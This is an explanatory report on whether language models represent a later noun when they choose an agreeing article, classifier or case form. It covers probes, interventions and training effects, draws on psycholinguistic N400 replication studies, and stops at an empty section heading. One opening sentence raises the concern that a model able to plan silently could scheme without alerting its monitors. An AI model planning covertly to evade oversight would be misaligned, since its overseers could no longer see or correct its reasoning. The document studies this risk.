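# Grammatical Agreement Across Languages as a Test of Lookahead in Language Models

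## Words whose form depends on a later word

A capable language model completes the fragment "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". It writes from left to right, one small piece of text at a time, so it must write "an" before "accountant". Yet "an" is right only because "accountant" starts with a vowel sound. If the next word were "bookkeeper", the article would have to be "a".

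Many languages have words like this "an", whose form depends on another word. This matching is usually called grammatical agreement. Linguists tend to reserve that term for features such as gender and number and treat "a" and "an" as a sound pattern, but here it covers both. The word or ending that changes is the *agreeing form*, and the word that determines its form is the *trigger*. In the example, "an" is the agreeing form and "accountant" is the trigger.

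When the trigger comes second, a model that produces the correct agreeing form may already have represented the trigger internally. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tests for this with sentences like the accountant one. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test, with questions whose answers are nouns such as "an eye" or "a heart". Safety is part of the motive. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model that can plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it.

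### How a model writes one token at a time

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies three small models most closely, and in these "a" and "an" are one token each. In the French model Lucie, the article "l'" is two tokens.

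Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, partly by using attention to fetch information from earlier positions. The vector at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*. Ma and Rui (2026) write it as $h_{\ell,i}$, for layer $\ell$ and position $i$, in *Where's the Plan?*. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, which leaves a lot of room for information that never appears in the output.

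At the last position the model turns its final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$P_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_t^{L})\big)$$

Here $t$ is the current position, $L$ is the number of layers, norm rescales the vector, and $W$ is a matrix with one row per token. Multiplying by $W$ gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Computing these probabilities for the next token is called *next-token prediction*. In the accountant sentence, the current position is "is". Any information that makes "an" more likely has to pass through the hidden state there, which may include information from the hidden states at "financial" and "records".

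A sampling procedure then picks one token from the distribution, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again with "an" in its input. It can't go back and change the article if a noun that needs "a" turns out to be more probable.

Sion (2026) cautions in *Before the Choice* that layers are successive transformations of a representation and should not be read as a timeline, with the model "thinking of" the noun at layer 20 and settling on it at layer 30. For the same reason, a measurement taken before the output appears may still come after the model has, in effect, determined that output internally. "Earlier" and "later" below refer to positions in the text.

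### Sound, gender, case and classifiers

Sound is the simplest thing an agreeing form can depend on. "A" and "an" are *allomorphs*, different shapes of one grammatical element, and the choice between them depends on the first sound of the next word, not its spelling, as Kim and Lee's examples "a university" and "an hour" show. Italian does the same with "un libro" ("a book") and "uno studente" ("a student"). The next word need not be the noun, so "an accountant" becomes "a chartered accountant". This complicates tests of lookahead, because a model that has "accountant" firmly represented may still correctly write "a".

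*Grammatical gender* sorts nouns into classes that other words have to match. German has three: "der Löffel" ("the spoon", masculine), "die Gabel" ("the fork", feminine) and "das Messer" ("the knife", neuter). The meanings of these nouns don't determine their gender, so a writer has to know the particular noun to choose the right article. In "die kleine Gabel" ("the little fork"), an adjective separates the two, but the article still has to match the noun two words later.

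An article's form can also depend on both the gender of its noun and the first sound of the next word. French has "le livre" ("the book", masculine) and "la maison" ("the house", feminine), but both articles become "l'" before a vowel, as in "l'école" ("the school"). In "la grande école", the article shows gender again because "grande" begins with a consonant. In Spanish, "agua" ("water") is feminine but takes "el" because it begins with a stressed "a".

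*Case* marks the role of a noun phrase in its clause. In German, "der Hund schläft" ("the dog sleeps") uses the nominative, the case of subjects, and "ich sehe den Hund" ("I see the dog") uses the accusative, the ordinary case for objects. But "ich helfe dem Hund" ("I help the dog") uses the dative, because the verb "helfen" takes a dative object. So a German article can have two triggers at once, the noun for its gender and the verb for its case.

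Twelve combinations of gender and case would seem to call for twelve articles. German makes do with six, which Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, set out for the singular like this:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

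*Syncretism* is the use of one form for several grammatical functions. In German, "der" goes with a masculine subject ("der Löffel", "the spoon") but also with a feminine noun in the dative ("mit der Gabel", "with the fork"). This limits what an experimenter can learn from the article alone. Masculine and neuter nouns share the dative article "dem", so a model can write it correctly without any information about whether the masculine "Löffel" or the neuter "Messer" ("knife") will follow. Telling those nouns apart by their articles requires a case where the forms differ, such as the nominative.

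Chinese, by contrast, has many agreeing forms. Between a number and a noun it requires a *classifier*, also called a measure word, which is a bit like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen's examples include "sì pǐ mǎ" ("four [classifier] horses"), "sì tóu niú" ("four [classifier] cows") and "yì zhī niǎo" ("one [classifier] bird"). "An" rules out only words that start with a consonant, while "pǐ" allows almost no nouns except those for horses and their relatives. The right answer is less clear-cut in Chinese, however, because speakers can often use the general classifier "gè" instead, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their ten sentences do not all have a single correct form.

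The table collects these cases, together with some whose trigger comes first.

| Language | Agreeing form | Trigger | Usual distance | Trigger comes later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | a / an | first sound of the next word | next word | yes |
| French | le or la / l' | first sound of the next word | next word | yes |
| Italian | un / uno | first sounds of the next word | next word | yes |
| Spanish, French | el / la, le / la | gender of the noun | next word, or after an adjective | yes |
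| German | der / die / das | gender of the noun | next word, or after adjectives | yes |
| Chinese | classifier (pǐ, tóu, zhī and many more) | the noun | next word, or after a description | yes |
| German, Japanese | case of an object (den / dem, o / ni) | verb at the end of the clause | one word to a whole clause | yes, if the verb is final |
| German | auxiliary hat / ist ("has" / "is", both used for the past) | participle at the end of the clause | often several words | yes |
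| English | there is / there are | number of the noun phrase that follows | next word or two | yes |
| English | is / are after its subject | number of the subject | previous word, or several words back | no |
| Korean | object particle eul / reul | last sound of the noun | directly attached | no |
| Turkish | "at" or "in" ending -de, -te / -da, -ta | last vowel of the noun | directly attached | no |

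In German, the participle at the end of a sentence can determine whether the auxiliary in second place is "hat" or "ist". "Gewohnt" takes "hat" in "Sie hat lange in Berlin gewohnt" ("She lived in Berlin for a long time"), and "gefahren" takes "ist" in "Sie ist gestern nach Berlin gefahren" ("She went to Berlin yesterday").

### When the trigger comes first

Korean marks an object with the particle "eul" after a consonant and "reul" after a vowel, so "book" as an object is "chaek-eul" and "apple" is "sagwa-reul". The noun is already in the text when a model chooses the particle. Turkish vowel harmony works the same way. The vowel in the ending for "at" depends on the noun before it, so "at home" is "evde" and "at school" is "okulda". A model has to know something about the sounds of the noun to get these forms right, but it does not have to look ahead.

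Kim and Lee gave models invented tokens as triggers and changed only the part of each token's vector that encodes the relevant sound. The choice of form shifted in the expected direction in all four languages they tried besides English: Korean, Turkish, French and Italian. They could test whether the model forecasts the trigger only in English, French and Italian, because in Korean and Turkish the trigger comes before the form that depends on it, so there is nothing to forecast. Knowing which form goes with a word is therefore separate from representing that word before it appears, which makes languages like Korean a useful comparison.

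Ordinary English subject-verb agreement also needs no lookahead. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb has to match "keys", four words back, rather than the nearer noun "cabinet", so the sentence tests memory and grammar. Hanna and Ameisen found a way to reverse the order, as did Maar and colleagues. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", the verb comes before the number that determines its form, and the model has to do the subtraction, or something equivalent, before it writes "is".

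So whether a form requires lookahead depends more on the word order of the particular sentence than on the grammatical category. The dative in "ich helfe dem Hund" ("I help the dog") requires no lookahead to the verb, because the verb comes before it. In the subordinate clause "dass ich dem Hund helfe" ("that I help the dog"), the verb comes at the end, so the dative does require lookahead. Even when a trigger comes later in the sentence, it may already have appeared in the prompt, for instance in a text that the model is translating, and then the model can look it up instead of anticipating it.

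Drechsel and colleagues note that the text to the left of a German article is not enough to determine it, because the gender depends on a noun still to come. When they wanted left-to-right models to fill in articles, they had to add a component that could see both sides. This limit applies to running text in general, so a test of lookahead also needs sentences in which the words before the article make one noun, or one kind of noun, very likely. "Someone who handles financial records is" does this fairly well.

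### Lookahead, commitment and planning

*Lookahead* here means that a model uses a representation of a later word when it chooses an earlier one. The model need not have settled on one later word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it predicts a sentence will end in "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. Adding the probabilities of the nouns that take each article gives 0.7 for "an" and 0.3 for "a". If sampling draws "an", "bookkeeper" is ruled out and the probability of "accountant" rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If it draws "a", the sentence ends in "bookkeeper". The article is correct either way, but the random draw partly determines which noun follows.

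*Commitment* is the stronger condition in which the lookahead is concentrated on one particular word. An experiment in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason not to assume it. On a task with more than one correct branch, the models' internal states held more information about correct branches they did not take than about unrelated decoys. For a model trained on next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 on the short version of the task and 1.45 on the long one. The experiment did not test grammar, but it suggests that a model can represent several options at once.

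Two more terms come from the 2026 papers on planning. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model that has read $n$ tokens engages in *forward planning* if it has a representation of a token or concept that causes it to output that token at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$. It engages in *backward planning* if the same representation also causes it to write a context that fits the planned word. In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" would have to cause the model to output "accountant" two tokens later (forward planning) and "an" just before it (backward planning).

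Their example of the difference between forward and backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which a model can predict without any information about capitals. Agreeing forms are useful test cases because the form of the earlier word depends on the planned one.

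Maar and colleagues define the terms a little differently. In forward planning, a model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later "goal" tokens, and in backward planning it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. For planning to be *successful*, the representation must help cause the goal tokens, and the tokens in between must make the goal more likely. Both teams therefore require causal evidence of planning, and this report uses both terms with that requirement. The definitions differ in a way that matters for articles, because Maar and colleagues' "property" of a goal token could be as minimal as "starts with a vowel", which would be enough to choose "an" without representing any particular noun.

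Causal evidence matters because it is easy to confuse three questions: whether the agreeing form is correct, whether a researcher can decode the later word from the model's hidden states, and whether a representation of the later word causes the form. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A model may write a correct "an" because it has learned that descriptions of this sort tend to go with "an". Decoding is also easy in some settings. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, anyone could predict many of its future tokens from its hidden states, even though the model does no planning.

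They also tested a more realistic case, in which they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. They trained a *probe*, a small model that reads a property off another model's hidden states, to guess the animal in advance. On Llama-3 8B the probe did well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7. Then they replaced the hidden states at the end of one prompt with those from the end of another. If those states had fixed the animal, it should have changed to match the other prompt. In every model they tested, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases.

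Ma and Rui found the same gap in rhyming couplets, where the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B ended the second line in the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models evidently got the rhyme from somewhere else, even though the hidden state at the line break contained it.

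Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) use "lookahead" more loosely in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, applying it when hidden states carry decodable information about coming events in a story. They acknowledge that stronger causal accounts need effects both on the later target and on the words that prepare for it. Decodable information alone does not yet meet the definition above, because nobody has shown that the model uses it.

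A failure to decode is also weak evidence. In a small symbolic world, Sion tried to decode from a model's hidden states which of the routes the model had not chosen could be continued. The decoder scored 0.521, where guessing gives 0.5. Sion concludes only that this decoder did not find such a representation in this setting, not that the model had none.

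## Why a correct article does not prove that the noun was planned

A model that writes "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" has the right article, but could have produced it in at least three ways.

The simplest alternative explanation is the *co-occurrence account*, in which the model predicts the agreeing form from the context without representing the trigger, here the noun. For example, descriptions of people who keep accounts often come before "an" in ordinary text because many of those people are accountants or auditors, and a model could learn that link directly.

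Alternatively, the model might represent a weighted set of likely nouns and favour whichever article the weights jointly support. This already counts as lookahead.

Or the model might commit. It represents "accountant" in particular, and "an" follows from that. (It might also store "an accountant" as one long word, an objection that Hanna and Ameisen answer with their sentences about numbers.)

### Adding up the nouns

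Suppose that the next word is certain to be "a" or "an". Let $c$ be the context and $w$ the word after the article. The rules of probability give

$$P(\text{an}\mid c)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid c)\,P(\text{an}\mid w,c)$$

English grammar fixes the last factor. It is 1 if $w$ starts with a vowel sound and 0 if it doesn't, so only the vowel-initial words, the set $V$, are left in the sum:

$$P(\text{an}\mid c)=\sum_{w\in V}P(w\mid c)$$

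Suppose the possible nouns are "accountant" with a probability of 0.5, "bookkeeper" with 0.3, "auditor" with 0.1 and "clerk" with 0.1. The probabilities of the nouns that start with a vowel add up to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so "an" has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. If the sentence had a 10% chance of continuing with a word other than "a" or "an", such as "usually", both probabilities would fall by a tenth, to 0.54 and 0.36.

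The sum is over the words that could come right after the article, which need not be nouns. If "accountant" is preceded by "chartered" a fifth of the time, then 0.1 moves from "accountant" to "chartered", which takes "a", and the probability of "an" drops to 0.5.

Once the sampler has drawn an article, the noun probabilities rescale like this:

| Noun | Before the article | After "an" | After "a" |
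|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 | 0 |
| bookkeeper | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| auditor | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 | 0 |
| clerk | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

Over many samples, the model writes "an accountant" about half the time (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5). It would appear equally often if the model drew the noun first and then added the matching article. Reading even a thousand of these sentences would therefore not reveal whether the model chose the article or the noun first.

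The same arithmetic applies to a reader, who can use the article as evidence about the noun. In *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017) propose measuring how far the article shifts the reader's expectations, which is called Bayesian surprise. They show that the article's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability, closely approximates this quantity. In the simplified example the two are equal, because "an" multiplies the probability of every noun that remains possible by the same factor, 1/0.6. Reading "an" therefore gives 0.74 bits of information about the noun, and reading "a" gives 1.32 bits. Yan and colleagues also ask whether human readers weigh many candidates or predict just one or a few, which is this section's question about models.

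### Same probabilities, different mechanisms

The formula describes what a well-trained model should output, not how the model computes it. If 60% of such descriptions in the training text continue with "an", training pushes the model towards giving "an" a probability of 0.6, whatever computation produces that number. The model can use a direct link from the context to the article, or it can represent a weighted set of nouns and carry out the sum in the formula. It can even represent only "accountant", if that representation is weak enough to leave some probability for "a".

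Accuracy on ordinary text therefore can't distinguish between the three explanations. It is also a weak test. Far more English words start with a consonant than with a vowel, as Kim and Lee note, so a model that always wrote "a" would usually be right.

The explanations make different predictions when the words are rare or new. For example, a prompt might say that the village word for a clockmaker is "ombrin" and that Lena makes clocks, then end with "Lena is therefore". No training text links this context to "an". A model that relied on co-occurrence would probably fall back on "a", which is more common and also fits "clockmaker". A model that retrieved "ombrin" before choosing the article could write "an".

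This would still be easier than predicting a noun that isn't in the prompt. Kim and Lee's tests with invented tokens are also easier in this way, because the token appears in the Chinese sentence that the model translates into English. A model can't have memorised the article for a token that never occurred in its training data, so these tests are evidence against the explanation that it uses a stored list of nouns and their articles.

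Interventions are the other way to separate the explanations. Suppose that an experimenter could cleanly remove one noun from the model's hidden state at "is", and that the remaining nouns would then share out its probability. In the running example, the probability of "an" would change like this:

| Removed noun | Co-occurrence | Weighted set | Commitment to "accountant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
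| "accountant" | 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 | falls, by an amount that depends on what replaces it |
| "bookkeeper" | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 | 0.6 |

Removing the most likely noun tests the co-occurrence account, but it doesn't distinguish a weighted set of nouns from a commitment to one, because the probability of "an" falls in both cases. To tell them apart, the experimenter also has to remove another likely noun. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the expected noun, their models became less likely to write a correct "an". This is good evidence that the article doesn't come from a direct link to the context alone, but it doesn't show that the model had committed to that noun. Part of the probability may also come directly from the context and part through the nouns.

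Kim and Lee's forecasting experiment leaves the same question open. They trained a map from the hidden state before the article to the model's whole probability distribution over the word after the article, not to a single noun. The map could succeed whether the hidden state encodes one noun or several. They also kept only examples in which the text matched the model's top prediction for both the article and the word after it, which probably favours contexts with one clear candidate.

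### Chance enters only at the output

A *forward pass* is one run of the model from its input to a set of probabilities. It is deterministic, so the same text and weights always give the same hidden states, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Randomness enters only afterwards, when the sampler draws a token.

This limits what it can mean for a model to commit to a noun. Suppose that "accountant" and "bookkeeper" are equally likely. A person could silently pick one and then say the matching article, but a model can't. If it runs a hundred times on the same fragment, its hidden state at "is" is the same every time, and the sampler picks "an" in some runs and "a" in others. So an experimenter will never find that this state contains "accountant" in the runs that go on to "an accountant" and "bookkeeper" in the runs that go on to "a bookkeeper".

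*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a model that says it has thought of an object has not picked one. Instead, a set of objects fits the answers given so far, and each new answer shrinks that set. The paper adds that this description is not meant to imply that the model explicitly represents the possibilities, so "a set of nouns" in this sense could be only a description of the output probabilities.

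*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports a small test of a similar game. ChatGPT claimed to have picked a secret number in all five games, but in four of them it invented a number when the experimenter asked for it. Five games on one account are not much evidence about how often this happens. The paper proposes storing the number outside the model as a remedy, and leaves open whether training could give a model compact private memory.

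A deterministic model can still have a secret number. It could compute 37 from the words of the conversation, represent it at the position where it writes that it has picked a number, and retrieve it later through attention. But it would compute 37 every time the conversation began with those exact words. Similarly, a model can commit to a noun as long as the context determines which noun it is. The clearest case is when one noun has nearly all of the probability.

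When several nouns are about equally likely, random sampling has to settle the choice somewhere in the text, often at a word before the article. If the sampler happens to draw "chartered" a few words earlier, "accountant" may be close to certain by the time the model reaches an article. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can also name the noun there, and then it only has to look back at that noun to choose the article.

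A third possibility is to put random characters at the start of the prompt. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a meaningless random string before each example, then gave them new strings and always took the most probable token. The models still produced varied and original answers, in some settings more than with ordinary sampling. One explanation they offer is that without the string, a model has to consider many possible answers at once and compute a distribution over all their tokens, while with it the model can work out a single answer. They call this speculative and say they don't yet understand why the method works. If they are right, a random string could make a model commit to "accountant" in one run and "bookkeeper" in the next, although their tasks involved graphs, not articles.

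An experimenter also has to look for a commitment to the noun at a position before the article. In the running example, the probability of "accountant" rises from 0.5 to 0.83 once "an" is in the text, so a strong representation of "accountant" at the article may be a result of the article and not its cause.

### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining scores a model at each position by the surprisal of the token that comes next. The average score, the *loss*, goes down when the model's probabilities match the text. Suppose that "an" makes up 10% of indefinite articles overall, another invented figure, and that a model always gives it a probability of 0.1. In the accountant context, where the right value is 0.6, its average loss on the article is 2.05 bits. A model that outputs 0.6 has a loss of only 0.97 bits, so training rewards the right probability. But the reward is the same whether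 the model gets that probability from a direct link between the context and the article or by working out the likely nouns.

Training does less to encourage commitment to a single noun. If the model committed to "accountant" and gave "an" a probability of 0.99, its average loss would be 2.67 bits, because the text has "a" in 40% of cases. That is worse than ignoring the context. Pretraining should therefore favour a weighted set of nouns where several are plausible, and near-commitment only where one dominates.

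There is still reason to expect the model to use the noun to choose the article, because it has to learn most of what this requires anyway. One position later, it has to predict "accountant" from the same description. Once it has learned which nouns go with which descriptions, it only needs to learn the article for each noun, which it can do from every sentence in which the noun appears. If it linked descriptions directly to articles, it would have to learn the article separately for each kind of description. But this argument is only about efficiency, and a small model might do well enough with a few direct links and a strong preference for "a".

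In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) used a change in training to test whether models compute things for the benefit of later words. They distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might help with a later prediction. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it will be useful later. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

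Training can produce pre-caching because attention connects the positions. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and treat the weights used at position $i$ as a separate copy, $\theta_i$. The total adjustment that training makes to the shared weights $\theta$ follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with $j>i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the $j>i$ terms, a method they call *myopic training*, and compared the resulting model with an ordinary one.

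They first built a task in which computing values early should help. At each position, the model received a random number $x$ and a switch. The right output was $x$ if the switch was off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers if it was on. A model with two layers can hardly compute ten sines at the position where it needs the sum, so it does better if it computes each sine when it receives the number. The ordinary models did this, and a probe could read the sine from the hidden state after the first layer. Their normalised error was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, where 1.26 is the error of a model that always answers zero. The ordinary models did well even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about nine in ten sines were never used.

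The difference was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on short passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a model that could not use earlier positions at all 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier words was therefore available without pre-caching. The gap grew with size in the Pythia family, tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, though those runs started from models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale, but even the largest model they tested is very small by 2026 standards.

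Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a third source of such features, which they call *circuit sharing*. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at one position also runs at others. In the accountant sentence, the weights that help predict "accountant" after "is an" are also used one position earlier, at "is". Training on the noun could therefore put information about the noun there even if it did nothing for the article, which is another reason not to treat decodable information as evidence of use.

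Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on children's stories, with and without pre-caching. The models without it had a much higher loss, 3.29 against 2.53, so pre-caching clearly mattered for the text as a whole. But probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. A feature for a word's position in the story did depend on pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching, although they didn't test agreement with a later word.

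In a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature affected later predictions compared with the next one. The features with the most influence on later predictions contributed less than others to a readout of tokens up to five positions ahead. They see this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning. The result does suggest that researchers can decode later words from a model that doesn't specially prepare for them. But the readout only locates information about later words and doesn't show how the model uses it. The estimate also covers only the finished model and doesn't describe the training that produced it.

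These results do not show how much lookahead a model uses to choose articles, because a model can look ahead to an agreeing form's noun without pre-caching. At "is", information about "accountant" helps the model to predict the next token, "an", so training rewards it even without the terms with $j>i$. The same information then helps to predict the noun, which makes it a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' terms. It is also lookahead if the model uses it to choose the article. A perfectly myopic model could therefore plan its articles, though it would be much less likely to plan a rhyme eight words away. In line with this, *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly held information about the next few tokens, while models that had to find paths through a graph also held a good deal about later steps.

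### When training supplies the correct article

During pretraining, a model receives the true text up to each position, a method known as *teacher forcing*, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it gives "an" a low probability after "is", its loss is higher on that one token. It then receives "an" anyway and only has to predict "accountant".

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this can stop a model from learning to look ahead. They grant that writing one token at a time is no obstacle in principle, because the chain rule of probability can express any distribution over texts as a series of next-token predictions. They question whether training finds the right predictions.

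Their test case is a star-shaped graph with several paths leading out from the centre. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of the connections, and it has to write out the path to the goal. The first step is hard because the model has to trace the path back from the goal. Every later step is easy under teacher forcing, because the model receives the correct previous point and only has to look up what comes after it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Once a model has learned the cheat, the later steps no longer help it learn to trace the path, so it has to learn the first step from that step alone.

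The models fit up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but when tested they chose the right path about as often as guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a tenth of the time with ten. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, as expected if they had learned the cheat. Models that learned to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, solved the task. Hiding the correct previous steps during training also helped on some of the easier graphs, though *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently.

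Hanna and Ameisen apply the argument to agreement, noting that teacher forcing supplies the "an" even if a model fails to plan for it. They suggest this as one reason why planning might appear only in larger models, after training has used up the simpler ways of lowering the loss. But agreement is only partly comparable to the star graph task, where the hard first step takes a chain of operations and getting part of the chain right does not lower the loss. Finding a likely noun for a description is much simpler, and a partial answer already improves the probability of the article. The model is also trained directly to predict the noun, one position later. So teacher forcing should weaken the pressure to look ahead to a noun without removing it.

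A task from Nagarajan and colleagues requires a lookahead closer in length to the article's. Their models had to write two "siblings" followed by their shared "parent", from a set of families learned in training. The natural method is to choose the parent first, although it comes last. Under teacher forcing, the model sees both siblings before it predicts the parent, so it can look up what they have in common and isn't trained to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn which siblings go together pair by pair. With $m$ parents and $n$ children each, that takes on the order of $mn^2$ examples instead of $mn$. When they also trained a 2-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens at once, the share of its answers that were valid, new and distinct rose nearly fivefold. Even a lookahead of two tokens can therefore take much more data to learn, though the model doesn't fail outright.

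In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model that writes "a" has to continue from "a", and the reward depends on the whole answer. Hanna and Ameisen think that such training may put more pressure on a model to plan, though they did not test this. For articles, the added pressure may be slight when several nouns would fit, because a model that has written "a" can continue with "bookkeeper". The pressure should be greater when only one noun is right, because a model that has written the wrong article must then give a wrong answer, make a grammatical mistake or put an adjective before the noun.

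## What readers and listeners predict from articles, classifiers and case markers

We can't tell from a correct article how a model chose it, and a similar problem arises with people. Psychologists have studied it for about twenty years with sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly". Most people expect a kite. If the next word is "an", they can tell before seeing a noun that the word after it will not be "kite".

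In these experiments, a context leads people to expect a particular noun. The experimenter then measures their response to an agreeing form that comes before the noun and either fits the expected noun or doesn't. The noun hasn't appeared yet, so it can't cause the response. The meaning of the article shouldn't cause it either, because "a" and "an" mean the same thing.

Responses to the noun itself are harder to interpret because they may reflect prediction or *integration*, psychologists' term for the work of fitting a word into the sentence after reading or hearing it. People may process "kite" more easily than "airplane" because they predicted it, or because a boy flying a kite makes more sense once they know the word.

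In all these experiments, the experimenter supplies the article. The experiments can show that people represent the noun early enough to affect how they process an earlier word, but not that anyone uses that representation to choose the earlier word. Evidence about speakers, who have to choose the word themselves, comes from other experiments.

### The N400

Most of this research uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Experimenters align the recordings from many sentences to the moment a particular word appears, then average them. About 400 milliseconds after that moment, the voltage reaches a negative peak called the *N400*, which is strongest over the centre and back of the head. Every word produces an N400, but more expected words produce smaller ones. "Don't touch the wet dog" produces a larger N400 at its last word than "Don't touch the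 wet paint".

Experimenters measure how expected a word is by asking a separate group of people to continue the sentence from a given point. The share who continue with that word is its *cloze probability*. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018) report in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* that, for the kite sentence, 86% of people continue "to fly" with "a", and 89% continue "to fly a" with "kite".

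### The original experiment with "a" and "an"

DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005) showed 32 people 80 sentences of this kind, at two words per second. Each context continued with either the more expected article and noun ("a kite") or a less expected pair ("an airplane"). The contexts ranged from very predictable to barely predictable. As expected, the N400 at the noun shrank as the noun's cloze probability rose. The N400 at the article also shrank as the article's cloze probability rose, with a correlation of 0.68 at the electrode on the top of the head.

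DeLong and colleagues concluded that readers can predict the first sound of a coming noun, because only that sound seems to make "an" a worse fit than "a". They also concluded that readers predict in degrees, because the response changed gradually with cloze probability. Readers would then be anticipating several possible nouns at once rather than committing to one.

An average across readers can't really establish whether each reader predicts a word only partially. If 60% of readers commit fully to "kite" and the rest predict nothing, the average response would look as if everyone had predicted "kite" at 60% strength. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a language model, whose hidden state is the same on every run.

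The correlation was also weakly supported. DeLong and colleagues sorted 2,560 readings of an article into ten groups by cloze probability, averaged each group, and correlated only the ten averages. Nieuwland and colleagues point out that the lowest group contained 37.5% of the readings and the highest only about 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.09 to 0.92.

### The nine-laboratory replication

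Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine British laboratories, using the original 80 contexts with slight changes for British readers. They analysed data from 334 people, more than ten times the original number, and registered their main analyses in advance.

They first repeated the original correlation analysis in each laboratory. At the nouns, six laboratories found the expected pattern and two more came close. At the articles, no laboratory found it at the electrodes where DeLong and colleagues had. Two laboratories found a significant correlation in the opposite direction.

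Their other main analysis used every individual reading and allowed for differences between people and between sentences. They estimated how much the voltage changes as cloze probability goes from 0 to 100%. The estimate was 2.22 microvolts for nouns (confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69) and 0.29 microvolts for articles (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.67, p = 0.13). So the article effect may be zero, and it is very unlikely to be as large as the 1.25 microvolts they read off the original graphs.

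Even the 0.29 may be partly noise. The voltage already showed a similar trend, of 0.16 microvolts, in the 400 milliseconds or so before the article appeared, when readers couldn't have known which article was coming. When Nieuwland and colleagues corrected for the voltage over the whole half second before the article, the estimate fell to 0.14.

They also tested whether their readers were sensitive to the rule. The same people read short sentences with a right or a wrong article, such as "David found an apple" and "David found a apple". In every laboratory, the wrong article produced a clear P600, a late brain response, at the noun. The readers therefore knew the rule, but they showed little sign of having applied it to a noun they hadn't yet seen.

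### Replies and reanalyses

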